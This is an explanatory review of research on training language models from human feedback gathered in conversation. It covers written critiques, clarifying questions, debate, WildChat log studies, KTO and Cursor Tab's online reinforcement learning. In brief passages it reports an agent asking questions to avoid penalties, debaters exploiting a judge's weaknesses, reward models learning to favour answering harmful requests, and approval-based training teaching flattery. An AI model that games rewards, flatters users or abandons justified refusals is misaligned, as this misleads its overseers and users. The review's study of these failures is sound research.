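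In the offline stage, Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, wrote eight answers to each problem, and Luo and colleagues kept one correct and one incorrect answer. Another model, GPT-5-nano, commented on both. Qwen2.5-7B then learned to write each answer after reading the comment on it.

In the online stage, the policy received a favourable comment and generated an answer to match it. GPT-5-nano then wrote a new comment on the answer, and the policy trained on the two together. For example, if the policy received "short and clear" but generated a rambling page, it trained on that page paired with the comment "rambling".

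The comparison below uses average accuracy on five maths tests and three general reasoning tests. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method from the Meta experiments, used numerical scores from GPT-5-nano.

| Training | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Offline, imitating correct answers | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Offline, with comments | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
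| Imitating correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Offline, then online, with comments | 38.7 | 47.8 |

Comments did about as well as the best use of scores from the same model. That is impressive for a new method, but it doesn't show that the extra information in the comments helped. Maths may be a poor test of this, since a score already captures whether an answer is right. Most of the improvement in maths (9.9 points, compared with 1.8 offline) came online, where both the answers and the comments were new.

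The phrase "without scalar rewards" in the title is also a little too strong, because Luo and colleagues used correctness to choose the offline answers and GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as favourable. Some of the favourable comments praised brevity. These comments made the policy's answers shorter and shorter and training unstable until the researchers removed them.

How developers use written feedback seems to matter more than how much of it they have. When the same model was trained to write the critiques instead, much as Xu and colleagues' chatbots had learned to reproduce comments, its maths accuracy fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. The quality of the comments mattered less. In a smaller-batch version of the online experiment, accuracy was 32.8% with comments in the style of a casual user and 35.3% with comments in the style of a professional reviewer. But GPT-5-nano wrote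 both kinds, so these results don't show how well the method would work with real users who are vague or mistaken.

### Questions from the model

A model can sometimes avoid a bad draft, and the written correction that follows, by asking a question first. Suppose the tenant writes only "Write to my landlord about the broken boiler." The chatbot writes a cheerful first report of the problem. The tenant replies that the landlord has known for two weeks, so the second draft complains about the delay and demands a repair. The tenant then explains that they have already paid a plumber and want the money back, and the third draft asks for it. If each failed draft takes a minute to read and half a minute to correct, the two take three minutes of the tenant's time. The chatbot could have asked, "Does the landlord already know, and what do you want them to do?" Answering would take half a minute and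 make both failed drafts unnecessary.

A second tenant asks for three polite sentences telling the landlord for the first time that the boiler stopped on Monday and requesting a repair by Friday. Asking this tenant the same question wastes half a minute, because the request already contains the answers. With these times, the question is worth asking if it has more than a one-in-six chance of saving two drafts.

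Ordinary preference training can teach a model not to ask questions even when it should. A rater who compares a question with a finished note sees only one usable answer, and doesn't see the drafts that may follow.

#### Five minutes of questions

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model can find out what people want by asking them questions. Each of the 388 participants had up to five minutes. In their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), GPT-4 asked about one of three subjects: which articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, it asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented examples for the person to judge. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences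 or, for the articles, labelled existing examples.

GPT-4 then read what each person had provided and estimated the chance that they would say yes to new cases. If it estimated 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Yes-or-no questions beat written descriptions on all three subjects, though the study was too small to establish this for the moral one. For articles, questions, especially open ones, also did significantly better than labelled examples. Across all ten comparisons with written descriptions, GATE had the better final score in only six. People generally found answering questions no more tiring than writing a description, and often less tiring.

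Questions can help because people don't always know their own rules. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and later accepted one that ended in ".edu". For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with written descriptions than with no information from the person.

GATE only added the answers to GPT-4's prompt and didn't change its parameters. A developer could use the answers for training by labeling new outputs with GPT-4's predictions or by training on the conversations directly. Li and colleagues tested neither, so their result is about how well a few minutes of conversation describe a person, not how well a model learns from it.

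#### Rewarding an answer for what happens next

Training a model to ask useful questions requires a reward that looks beyond the next reply. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, obtained one by simulating the rest of the conversation. The policy writes a reply, and GPT-4o-mini, playing a user with a particular goal, responds to it. The two continue for a few turns, and the whole conversation receives the reward

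task success + engagement − min(λ × tokens, 1)

The first term measures whether the final document, program or answer meets the user's goal. Another model scores engagement, and the last term penalises long conversations by λ per token. The reward for the original reply is the average over several simulated continuations. Replies with high and low rewards can then form preference pairs for DPO, or PPO can train the policy on the reward.

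For the first tenant, a question would earn a good reward because the simulated answer leads to the right note. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for a program to split a text file into words. A reply that made several wrong assumptions scored higher on immediate helpfulness than a question about what the user needed, but the question scored much higher on the reward that accounted for later turns.

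Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way. In simulated document writing, rewards that accounted for later turns worked better than rewards for the next reply alone. The difference between online and offline DPO was small. Maths accuracy, for example, was 16.5% with online DPO and 15.5% with offline DPO, compared with 11.0% for the original model. The online version had also trained for longer, since it started from the offline one.

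They then asked 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a document with one of three assistants: the trained model, the original model, or the original model with instructions to ask questions. People were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model than with the original and spent 10.4% less time. They spent 15.6% less time with the trained model than with the instructed one, so the instructions made people slower than they were with the original model. The instructed model often asked unnecessary questions. The study supports the training as a whole, but it doesn't show that looking ahead beats a single-turn reward with real users, because none of them used a model trained on a single-turn reward.

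The trained model also asked for clarification too often. On a test that mixed clear and ambiguous requests, it asked about 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3% for the original model, but it also asked needlessly about 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. If failing to ask when needed is as bad as asking needlessly, the trained model does better than the original only when at least a third of requests are ambiguous. With the times in the boiler example, where a good question saves two and a half minutes overall and a bad one wastes half a minute, it does better once about 9% are ambiguous. The right amount of asking therefore depends on how bad a wrong draft is for the user, which a count of correct decisions doesn't measure. Rewards can also encourage a model to ask for bad reasons. One deployed agent, for example, asked questions to avoid penalties.

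### Debates that help people judge

People sometimes have to judge answers they can't check themselves. If the boiler note claims that the law requires a repair within 24 hours, a tenant may not know whether that is true. In a debate, one model defends the claim, another argues against it, and the tenant decides which is right. A developer could then record the winning answer as the preferred one in a preference pair and train a reward model or policy on it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a similar method in which a critic argues about a stronger model's answer and a weaker model acts as judge. The judge's verdict becomes the reward.

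In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. Two copies of a model that could read the story argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote the story, and software checked whether each quotation was real. The main alternative to debate was consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

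Two later experiments used questions about the real world. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested little-known scientific and technological developments. Their judges gave an answer before and after the debate, whereas Khan and colleagues compared different conditions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

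| Study | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 88, compared with 60 unaided | 78, compared with 60 unaided |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 63.2 before, 70.1 after | 61.4 before, 60.0 after |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3 before, 57.6 after | 51.3 before, 48.8 after |

The first result is the most impressive, but its conditions were also the most favourable. The judges had trained for the task, and the researchers kept only 21 of the original 30. The judges could also rely on verified quotations, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without these a debater could invent a story to support the wrong answer.

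In the newest experiment, debate helped the judges, about half of whom Carro and colleagues had arranged to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. The judges' final accuracy was 57.6%, still close to the 50% expected from guessing. The five human experiments had 507 judgements in total, or about 100 each, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten points. The results are therefore stronger evidence that debate corrected some mistakes than that it made these judges reliable.

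This difference in accuracy matters for training. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model trained on debates that people judged correctly 88% of the time would score the right answer about 2 points above the wrong one. At 57.6%, the gap would be only 0.3. In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, combining several people's verdicts with weights raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

#### Null results

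Debate had often failed to help in earlier experiments. Carro and colleagues cite two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues, in which short debates didn't improve people's answers about stories. They also cite 2024 work by Kenton and colleagues, in which debate didn't consistently beat direct answers when the language models acting as judges had the same information as the debaters.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changed people's answers to a related question that the debaters hadn't discussed. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a change that wasn't statistically significant. They describe the benefit as carrying over to related subtopics, but the result is too uncertain to support or rule out that claim. If the benefit doesn't carry over, developers would need a separate debate for almost every question they want to label.

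In most of these debates, the judge only reads the models' messages, which isn't interactive supervision by the definition used here. When Khan and colleagues let judges comment and ask questions after each round, accuracy was identical. Consultancy also let the judge ask questions, and it did worse than debate. The benefit of debate seems to come from hearing an opponent, at least when the judge knows too little to ask about the right things.

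Consultancy is a weak baseline, however. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that it could make judges trust the machine too much. The consultant is wrong in half the cases by design, while a useful assistant would presumably be wrong less often. *Confirmation bias* also describes a stronger baseline from earlier work, double consultancy, which gives the judge a consultant for each answer. Comparing debate with double consultancy would test whether the two sides' replies to each other help the judge.

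These experiments measured whether people judge answers correctly. None of them trained a model on the human verdicts, so they don't show whether doing so would improve the model. Carro and colleagues cite work with model judges in which training through debate raised accuracy in maths, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

Researchers often use models in place of people in dialogue experiments because a conversation takes minutes, while a comparison takes seconds. Li and colleagues tested this substitution by giving GPT-4 short descriptions of imaginary people and having it answer as they would. It imitated people well on questions about articles and email addresses but not on a moral question. Simulated users may therefore work when the answers follow from someone's hobbies or job, but fail when the answers depend on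 values.

Debate experiments also compare human and simulated judges. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people reached 88% accuracy with debate and the best model judges reached 76%, though both gained 28 points over answering unaided. On Carro and colleagues' questions, without an assigned starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after the debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models knew most of the answers beforehand, so they had less to learn from the debate and more opportunity to be misled by it. Researchers who had tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about people or about the other model.

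CollabLLM's simulated user also differs from a person in starting with a definite goal, which for document writing came from a finished article. It can answer a question about that article at once, while a real tenant may not have decided whether to ask for money back. It also answers patiently every time, and the penalty for long conversations is only a rough substitute for annoyance.

The behaviour learned from this simulated user helped real people, which is the best evidence in its favour. Still, one participant complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given. Participants received $10 per conversation and had to complete at least eight turns, so the study couldn't show how many would have given up after the second question.

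## Studies of logged conversations

Logs of chatbot conversations show what people do when they use a chatbot for their own purposes and nobody pays them to continue. Researchers outside AI companies mostly study two public collections. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for permission to publish the chats. It gathered about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. About 41% of the conversations had more than one user message, and the rest contain no user reply to the model's answer to learn from.

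*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) also contains a million conversations, from visitors to Chatbot Arena and to a demonstration of the Vicuna model. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) notes that these visitors came to probe and compare models. A complaint in these logs may therefore be part of a test, whereas WildChat users more often wanted the answer.

### From a chat to a training example

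Suppose a tenant asks for a note about a broken boiler, reads the draft and replies, "This never asks for a repair." The log contains no rating and no second draft to compare with the first, so developers have to construct a training example:

1. A language model reads the reply and decides whether it is feedback on the draft or a new request.
2. If it is feedback, the model decides whether the tenant approves or is complaining.
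3. The developers convert this into a low score for the draft, or into a preference pair in which a rewritten note beats the draft.
4. A filter removes doubtful examples, such as rewrites that are no better than the original.
5. The policy or a reward model trains on the rest.

The first two steps are harder than they look. *UPSHIFT* (2026) points out that a follow-up may advance the task instead of revising the answer. If the tenant writes "Now add my phone number", the draft may have been fine. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) explicitly instructs the model to ignore small talk and new questions when it looks for feedback.

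In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled whole conversations by hand and had GPT-4o-mini sort the same messages into praise, complaints and neither. The model matched their labels 55.4% of the time. Its reported accuracy was lower, 41.6%, on the simpler task of separating feedback from everything else. Merging praise and complaints into one category can't make the same answers less accurate, so both figures are best treated as rough.

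*WildFeedback* (2024), which selected WildChat conversations containing feedback, had similar trouble. Its GPT classifier found only 48.4% of the messages that people had labelled as dissatisfied, although 83.3% of its flags were correct. Agreement, adjusted for chance, was only 0.54 between two people and 0.50 between the classifier and a person. Some messages are ambiguous, so even a better classifier would not resolve all the disagreement.

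### Learning from a single thumbs-up

Many chatbots let users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. DPO can't use these clicks directly, because it needs two answers to the same prompt. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method that needs only one answer, labelled good or bad. The method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, is named after the psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

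In the notation used for DPO, let r be log(π(A)/π₀(A)) for an answer A. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the formula, which for a single answer comes to

KTO loss if A is good = λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))

KTO loss if A is bad = λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)))

Here z₀ is the reference point, which Ethayarajh and colleagues set to the policy's KL divergence from its starting model. The weights λ_D and λ_U let developers weight good and bad labels differently. With both weights at 1 and β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.5. Doubling the probability of a good note lowers the loss to 0.483 if z₀ is still zero. If z₀ has also risen to 0.69, the loss remains 0.5, because it falls only when the note's log probability has risen by more than the policy's KL divergence from its starting model.

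Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO by splitting preference pairs, labeling the preferred answer good and the other bad. With models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. It also matched DPO after they removed up to 90% of the good examples, which is encouraging because praise is scarce in real logs. But paid raters had judged every pair they were given, whereas users choose whether to click thumbs-up. The test therefore doesn't show whether KTO works when the labels come from an unusual group of users.

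### How often users give feedback

Two studies seem to conflict on how much feedback WildChat contains. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort user messages into five groups. The last column below leaves out first requests, which can't contain feedback because the model hasn't answered yet.

| Type of message | Share of all user messages | Share of follow-ups |
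|---|---|---|
| First request | 27.07% | – |
| New request | 40.40% | 55.4% |
| New attempt at the same task, with feedback | 26.51% | 36.4% |
| New attempt at the same task, no feedback | 4.77% | 6.5% |
| Praise | 1.25% | 1.7% |

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classified 10,000 follow-ups from a later edition of WildChat and found that 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. With the same denominator, the comparison is between 36% and 17%, a wider gap than between the headline figures.

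Most of the gap probably comes from how the studies define feedback. Jin and colleagues counted any refinement of the original request. In one of their examples, a user received 20 ideas for a summer camp and asked for 20 more, adding "make them creative". They gave their classifier only the user's first request and the later message, not the answer in between, so it couldn't assess whether the answer had fallen short. Peng and colleagues gave their classifier the answer and told it to rely only on strong, explicit evidence. They counted a follow-up question with no clear praise or criticism as neutral.

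When Peng and colleagues checked 200 of the classified messages by hand, about 14% of the neutral ones were questions related to the previous answer. Counting those as feedback would raise their feedback share from 17% to about 28%. The rest of the gap could come from the different classifiers or from filtering. Peng and colleagues kept only English and Chinese conversations and removed queries of fewer than five words. If the five-word minimum also applied to follow-ups, it would have removed most messages that said only "Thank you".

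The denominator in the first study isn't entirely clear either. WildChat conversations average 2.54 user messages, so first requests should make up 39% of all user messages, or about 21% of those in conversations with a follow-up. The reported 27% matches neither figure, and the count may have missed some conversations.

Both studies found very little praise, and Jin and colleagues suggest that satisfied users often just leave. Feedback is also concentrated in long conversations. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were new attempts with feedback. A few persistent users can therefore supply much of the data, and they may be working on unusually difficult tasks.

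The two studies interpret some messages in opposite ways. Jin and colleagues treat "Could you provide more details?" as a sign that the answer was unsatisfactory, while Peng and colleagues treat an interested follow-up question as a sign that it was good. Both readings are plausible, and the choice determines whether training makes the original answer more or less likely.

### What training on the logs achieved

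#### Rewrites and personas

Jin and colleagues tested two versions of their approach, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). In the first, the model rewrites an answer to follow the user's feedback, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite. In the second, the model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model picks the best and worst for online DPO. The reward model also receives a persona, a summary of up to five preferences inferred from the user's past messages. If a user has repeatedly asked for shorter notes, the reward model should favour short ones even when the user hasn't commented on the current note.

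The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the main test, OpenAI's o3 compared the policy's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, using held-out conversations and a persona for each user. Two control runs used the same methods without the user's feedback or persona. The last column shows the score on AlpacaEval, where no user history is available.

| Training | Win rate on WildChat users' requests | AlpacaEval |
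|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 |
| New answers written without the feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 |
| Rewrites that follow the feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 |
| Reward model without personas | 47.9 | 77.0 |
| Reward model with personas | 51.3 | 77.9 |

The rewrites raised the win rate by 19.5 points, but new answers written without the feedback raised it by 13.8, so users' feedback accounts for roughly six points. Personas account for about three. On AlpacaEval, each made a difference of less than one point. Ten people preferred the trained models' answers to the original's in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases, but they didn't compare them with answers from the control runs, so this doesn't show how much the users' messages contributed.

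Filtering mattered more than anything else Jin and colleagues tested. Rewrites improved the overall win rate by 23.4 points with filtering and by only 2.5 without it. The filter used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored below the original answer, along with pairs that seemed to come from poor prompts. Much of what the policy appeared to learn from user feedback may therefore have come from the reward model, which was trained on other people's comparisons.

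The conversations were also only partly real, because Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced all the answers with new ones from Llama to avoid training on GPT outputs. A tenant's complaint that a note never asks for a repair could then follow a Llama draft that does ask for one. Filtering would catch some of these mismatches, but it could miss a rewrite that scores well overall while "fixing" a fault the draft didn't have.

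They also report that average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. In this experiment, a program simulated the user and pointed out the first wrong step in a maths solution, using existing labels from human annotators. Real users who need help with a problem often can't find the wrong step, so the experiment shows the value of accurate criticism more than the value of logs.

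#### A reward model trained on reactions

Peng and colleagues kept the original answers and used users' reactions to train a reward model. They sorted reactions into five levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction, and dropped the neutral ones in the middle. This left 186,000 examples with scores from 1 to 4. The model estimates the chance that an answer deserves more than each of the lower scores, and its final score is

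R = 1 + P(more than 1) + P(more than 2) + P(more than 3)

If those chances are 90%, 50% and 10% for a boiler note, it scores 2.5. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, these should be comparable across prompts.

The larger of the two reward models, with 8 billion parameters, beat eight conventional ones on the hard part of a test of whether a model prefers accurate answers to stylish ones. It scored 69.7%, and the next best scored 62.8%. Although it was trained without any preference pairs, it came close to the best conventional model on a test of agreement with human preferences, scoring 62.5% to that model's 64.6%.

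Users often complain when a chatbot refuses a harmful request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data, where the refusal had been justified. When they trained a smaller reward model without the corrections, its accuracy at preferring proper refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy at preferring helpful answers to harmless requests rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, so it had learned to favour answering almost regardless of the request.

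Some of the labels the reward model learned from reflect another AI model's assessment rather than the user's. If a user's message was unclear, the instructions allowed the classifier to rate the answer itself, marking a good one as positive or a poor one as negative. Peng and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

They then used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama's average score across six tests was 58.1 before this training, 58.6 after offline DPO and 62.6 after online DPO. Online DPO with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, reached 60.4. The online runs used a pool of eight answers per prompt and the offline run used four, which may explain part of the difference. The pattern matches the experiments with simulated raters and, as in those experiments, no user reacted to the newly generated answers.

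#### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid classification, rewriting and reward models altogether. They show the model the user's follow-up and measure how it changes the probability of each word in the original answer. Strictly, they do this for each token, which may be only part of a word. The training signal for word i is

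log( probability of word i given the chat and the follow-up / probability of word i given the chat alone )

Suppose the boiler note opens by hoping that the landlord is having a wonderful week, and the tenant replies, "Too chatty." If the model gives "wonderful" a 20% probability without the reply and 5% with it, the signal is log(0.25), or −1.39, and training makes the word less likely in such notes. If the tenant had instead asked for the capital of Japan, the probabilities, and therefore the policy, would barely change. The method is called self-distillation because the model with the follow-up acts as a teacher for the same model without it.

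Four models were trained on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback. AlpacaEval scores rose from 49.3 to 51.9 for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 37.9 to 46.1 for the smaller Qwen3-4B, but the smaller model's score on difficult maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. When trained on randomly chosen WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and 0.6 on a test of following instructions, but lost 0.6 on the difficult prompts. Some of these changes are small enough that chance could explain them.

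The answers in these logs came from older GPT models, so the data were off-policy. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers halved its AlpacaEval score, which rules out imitation as the source of the gains. As a further control, shuffling the follow-ups between conversations would show how much of the benefit depends on what each user wrote.

Their most dramatic results involve simulated users. A language model played someone who wanted short, casual summaries, and after 50 exchanges the trained policy beat its starting version more than 85% of the time. When the preference was reversed after 250 exchanges, the policy soon adapted. This is evidence that the method can keep up with changing standards, a problem for stored comparisons. But unlike WildChat users, the simulated user commented on the same preference after every answer and was played by the same model that judged the results.

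### Why another study found the signal noisy

Liu and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They used GPT-4o-mini to write better answers to requests that had drawn complaints, showing it either the request alone or the complaint as well. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate these answers. The table gives their results with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, while WildBench has longer and more detailed requests from the same source as WildChat.

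| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on the original answers | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers that address the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

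Answers that addressed the complaint worked best on the short questions, but they did clearly worse than the other new answers on the long ones. The pattern was similar with LMSYS data, except that the complaints didn't help Mistral on MT-Bench.

One likely reason is that the policy is trained to answer the user's first request with a response that also satisfies a wish the user expressed only later. If the tenant's second message asks for a plumber by Friday, the policy may learn to put Friday deadlines in notes for people who never mentioned one. Guessing at unstated wishes could help when a request is vague and do harm when it is precise, which would fit the difference between the two tests. Jin and colleagues reduced this problem by including the persona in the prompt during training, so the policy could connect a preference with the person who held it.

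It also matters which model writes the new answers. GPT-4o-mini was stronger than most of the models in the logs and probably wouldn't have made many of the mistakes that users complained about. When a reward model compared GPT-4o-mini's answers to WildChat requests with and without the user's complaint, the answers that used the complaint won only 44% of the time, even though the complaint was included in the reward model's input. Jin and colleagues had a model revise its own answers, which gave the feedback more to correct.

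Liu and colleagues trained only on the new answers, whereas Jin and colleagues used DPO to contrast each rewrite with the original. In their tests, this worked better than training the model to imitate the rewrites. Jin and colleagues also filtered their data heavily, and their gain was small without the filter, so the two studies largely agree on the quality of raw feedback.

Because these differences occur together, comparing the studies can't show which matters most. The choice of test probably also explains some of the disagreement. Jin and colleagues got their best evidence for user feedback from a test that rewards personalisation. On AlpacaEval and on Liu and colleagues' harder test, feedback added little or nothing to what a model could learn from better answers alone.

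Liu and colleagues also found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for complying with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training. Since users also complained about justified refusals, training on either praise or criticism can push a model towards unsafe answers. Training on approval can also teach a model to flatter users, which is discussed later with the evidence on misleading feedback.

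### Who bothers to respond

Even if feedback were classified perfectly, it would come only from people who chose to give it. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 notes and 80% of them are good. If satisfied users rate 1% of the good notes and dissatisfied users rate 5% of the bad ones, the chatbot would receive 8 positive ratings and 10 negative ones.

| | Notes | Share rated | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
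| Good | 800 | 1% | 8 thumbs-up |
| Bad | 200 | 5% | 10 thumbs-down |

Only 8 of the 18 ratings are positive, so the recorded approval is 44% even though 80% of the notes are good. A million notes would get 8,000 thumbs-up and 10,000 thumbs-down, and approval would still be 44%.

The bias doesn't always mislead training. If the chatbot improves until 90% of its notes are good, it will receive 9 thumbs-up and 5 thumbs-down, and recorded approval will rise to 64%. That figure is still too low, but it moves in the right direction. The bias misleads training when the chance of responding changes. Doubling the response rate of satisfied users, perhaps by moving the thumbs-up button, would raise approval from 44% to 62% even if the notes were no better.

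Differences in how often users give feedback can also reverse a comparison between two kinds of note. Suppose friendly, rambling notes satisfy only 70% of users, but dissatisfied users find them awkward to criticise and do so 1% of the time. Per 1,000 notes, they receive 7 thumbs-up and 3 thumbs-down, for a recorded approval of 70%. Short notes satisfy 80% of users but have a recorded approval of only 44%. A policy trained to maximise recorded approval would learn to write friendly, rambling notes.

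Developers could correct the figures if they knew the response rates. In the first example, dividing 8 by 1% and 10 by 5% recovers the 800 good notes and 200 bad ones. To estimate the rates, developers could ask a random sample of users for a rating and follow up with those who ignore the question. KTO's weights can balance the number of good and bad labels, but developers still wouldn't know what silent users thought. A tenant who copied the note and a tenant who gave up in frustration may each appear in the logs as a one-message conversation.

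The people in the public logs are also unusual. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that WildChat was free, required no account and had looser usage limits than ordinary ChatGPT, and that heavy users dominate it compared with a random sample of chats from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that people may have chosen WildChat for sensitive or forbidden tasks. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in traffic in the later data of the 4.8-million-conversation edition that Peng and colleagues used, and excluded everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of the activity that wasn't real conversation.

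Still, these logs include far more people than a typical team of raters, and this diversity seems to help. Jin and colleagues got better results with data from 1,268 users than with the same amount from ten. Peng and colleagues likewise trained better reward models when they drew the same number of examples from ten times as many people.

### Consent and privacy

Chatbot developers get conversations at almost no extra cost, but they can't use all of them as training data. The WildChat service has unusually explicit terms. Before chatting, users have to accept an agreement on data collection, use and sharing, and then a second message that reads, "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." Anyone who declines can't use the service, so the collection contains conversations only from people who agreed. People with medical or legal questions may be less willing to agree,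 in which case training data from such logs would underrepresent what they want.

Chats that users agree to share are not necessarily anonymous. Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers and email addresses, and replaced IP addresses with codes. They acknowledge that researchers could still use the codes and browser details to link one person's conversations. RLHI depends on such links because it needs several conversations from the same user to build a persona.

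*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) notes that the chats often still contain private or identifying information, and that WildChat's creators have removed some users from the dataset at those users' request. The project releases incomplete data that other researchers must fill in from the official WildChat files, so later removals from WildChat can also apply to the project's data. Models already trained on a deleted conversation are harder to correct, because deleting the file doesn't change their parameters.

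The tenant's consent also doesn't cover other people mentioned in the conversation, such as the landlord, whose name, address and alleged negligence may appear in a note about a broken boiler.

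## Reports from products that retrain on user behaviour

When researchers train models on public conversation logs, the people in those logs never use the resulting models. A company with its own product can give users the retrained model, watch how they react and train again. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described two loops of this kind. Both use online feedback, because users judge the current model's outputs while training is under way, even though they are only trying to write software.

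### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's predicted next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

Wrong suggestions are distracting, so it is better to show nothing when the code doesn't reveal what the programmer will do next. One solution is a separate filter. Jain cites a 2022 analysis which found that GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to make no suggestion when it is unlikely to be right.

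Jain illustrates this with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance gets −0.15. Showing nothing always gets zero, so the best policy shows a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Rewards of 0.5 for acceptance and −0.5 for rejection would move the threshold to 50%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

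#### The policy gradient

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, which makes actions more likely if they earned a high reward and less likely if they earned a low one. Let s be the state of the user's code, a the policy's action, R(s, a) the reward and J the average reward. The change in the policy's parameters that raises J fastest is

∇J = average of R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term is the same as in COACH. Each accepted suggestion pushes the parameters towards making it more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each rejected one pushes them towards making it less likely, with a weight of 0.25.

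The average has to be taken over the actions of the policy being trained. Suppose that, in some situation, yesterday's policy made a suggestion 50% of the time and today's makes it 10% of the time. Yesterday's records then give that suggestion five times too much influence. Developers can correct for this by weighting each old record by the new probability divided by the old one, which is 0.2 here. But the correction can't supply users' reactions to suggestions that the old policy never made, and it becomes unreliable for suggestions that it rarely made. If a suggestion's probability has risen from 0.1% to 10%, each old record of it counts 100 times.

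Jain doesn't discuss this correction and says that the formula works only with fresh samples from the current policy, but the semi-online experiments at Meta suggest that slightly old samples do little harm. Cursor gets its samples by releasing each new version to users. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 updates a day, with at least 25 million requests between updates. No team of paid raters could judge outputs on that scale, although many requests don't lead to a visible suggestion.

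Users can't react to suggestions they don't see, so if Tab stops making a certain kind of suggestion, Cursor stops learning whether users would accept it. The policy therefore needs some randomness in what it shows, which means showing users some suggestions they will probably reject.

#### Fewer suggestions, more of them accepted

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If both percentages are relative and usage stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 25 of 79 and reject 54 instead of 75. That is an improvement, but a very good filter could have achieved it without better predictions.

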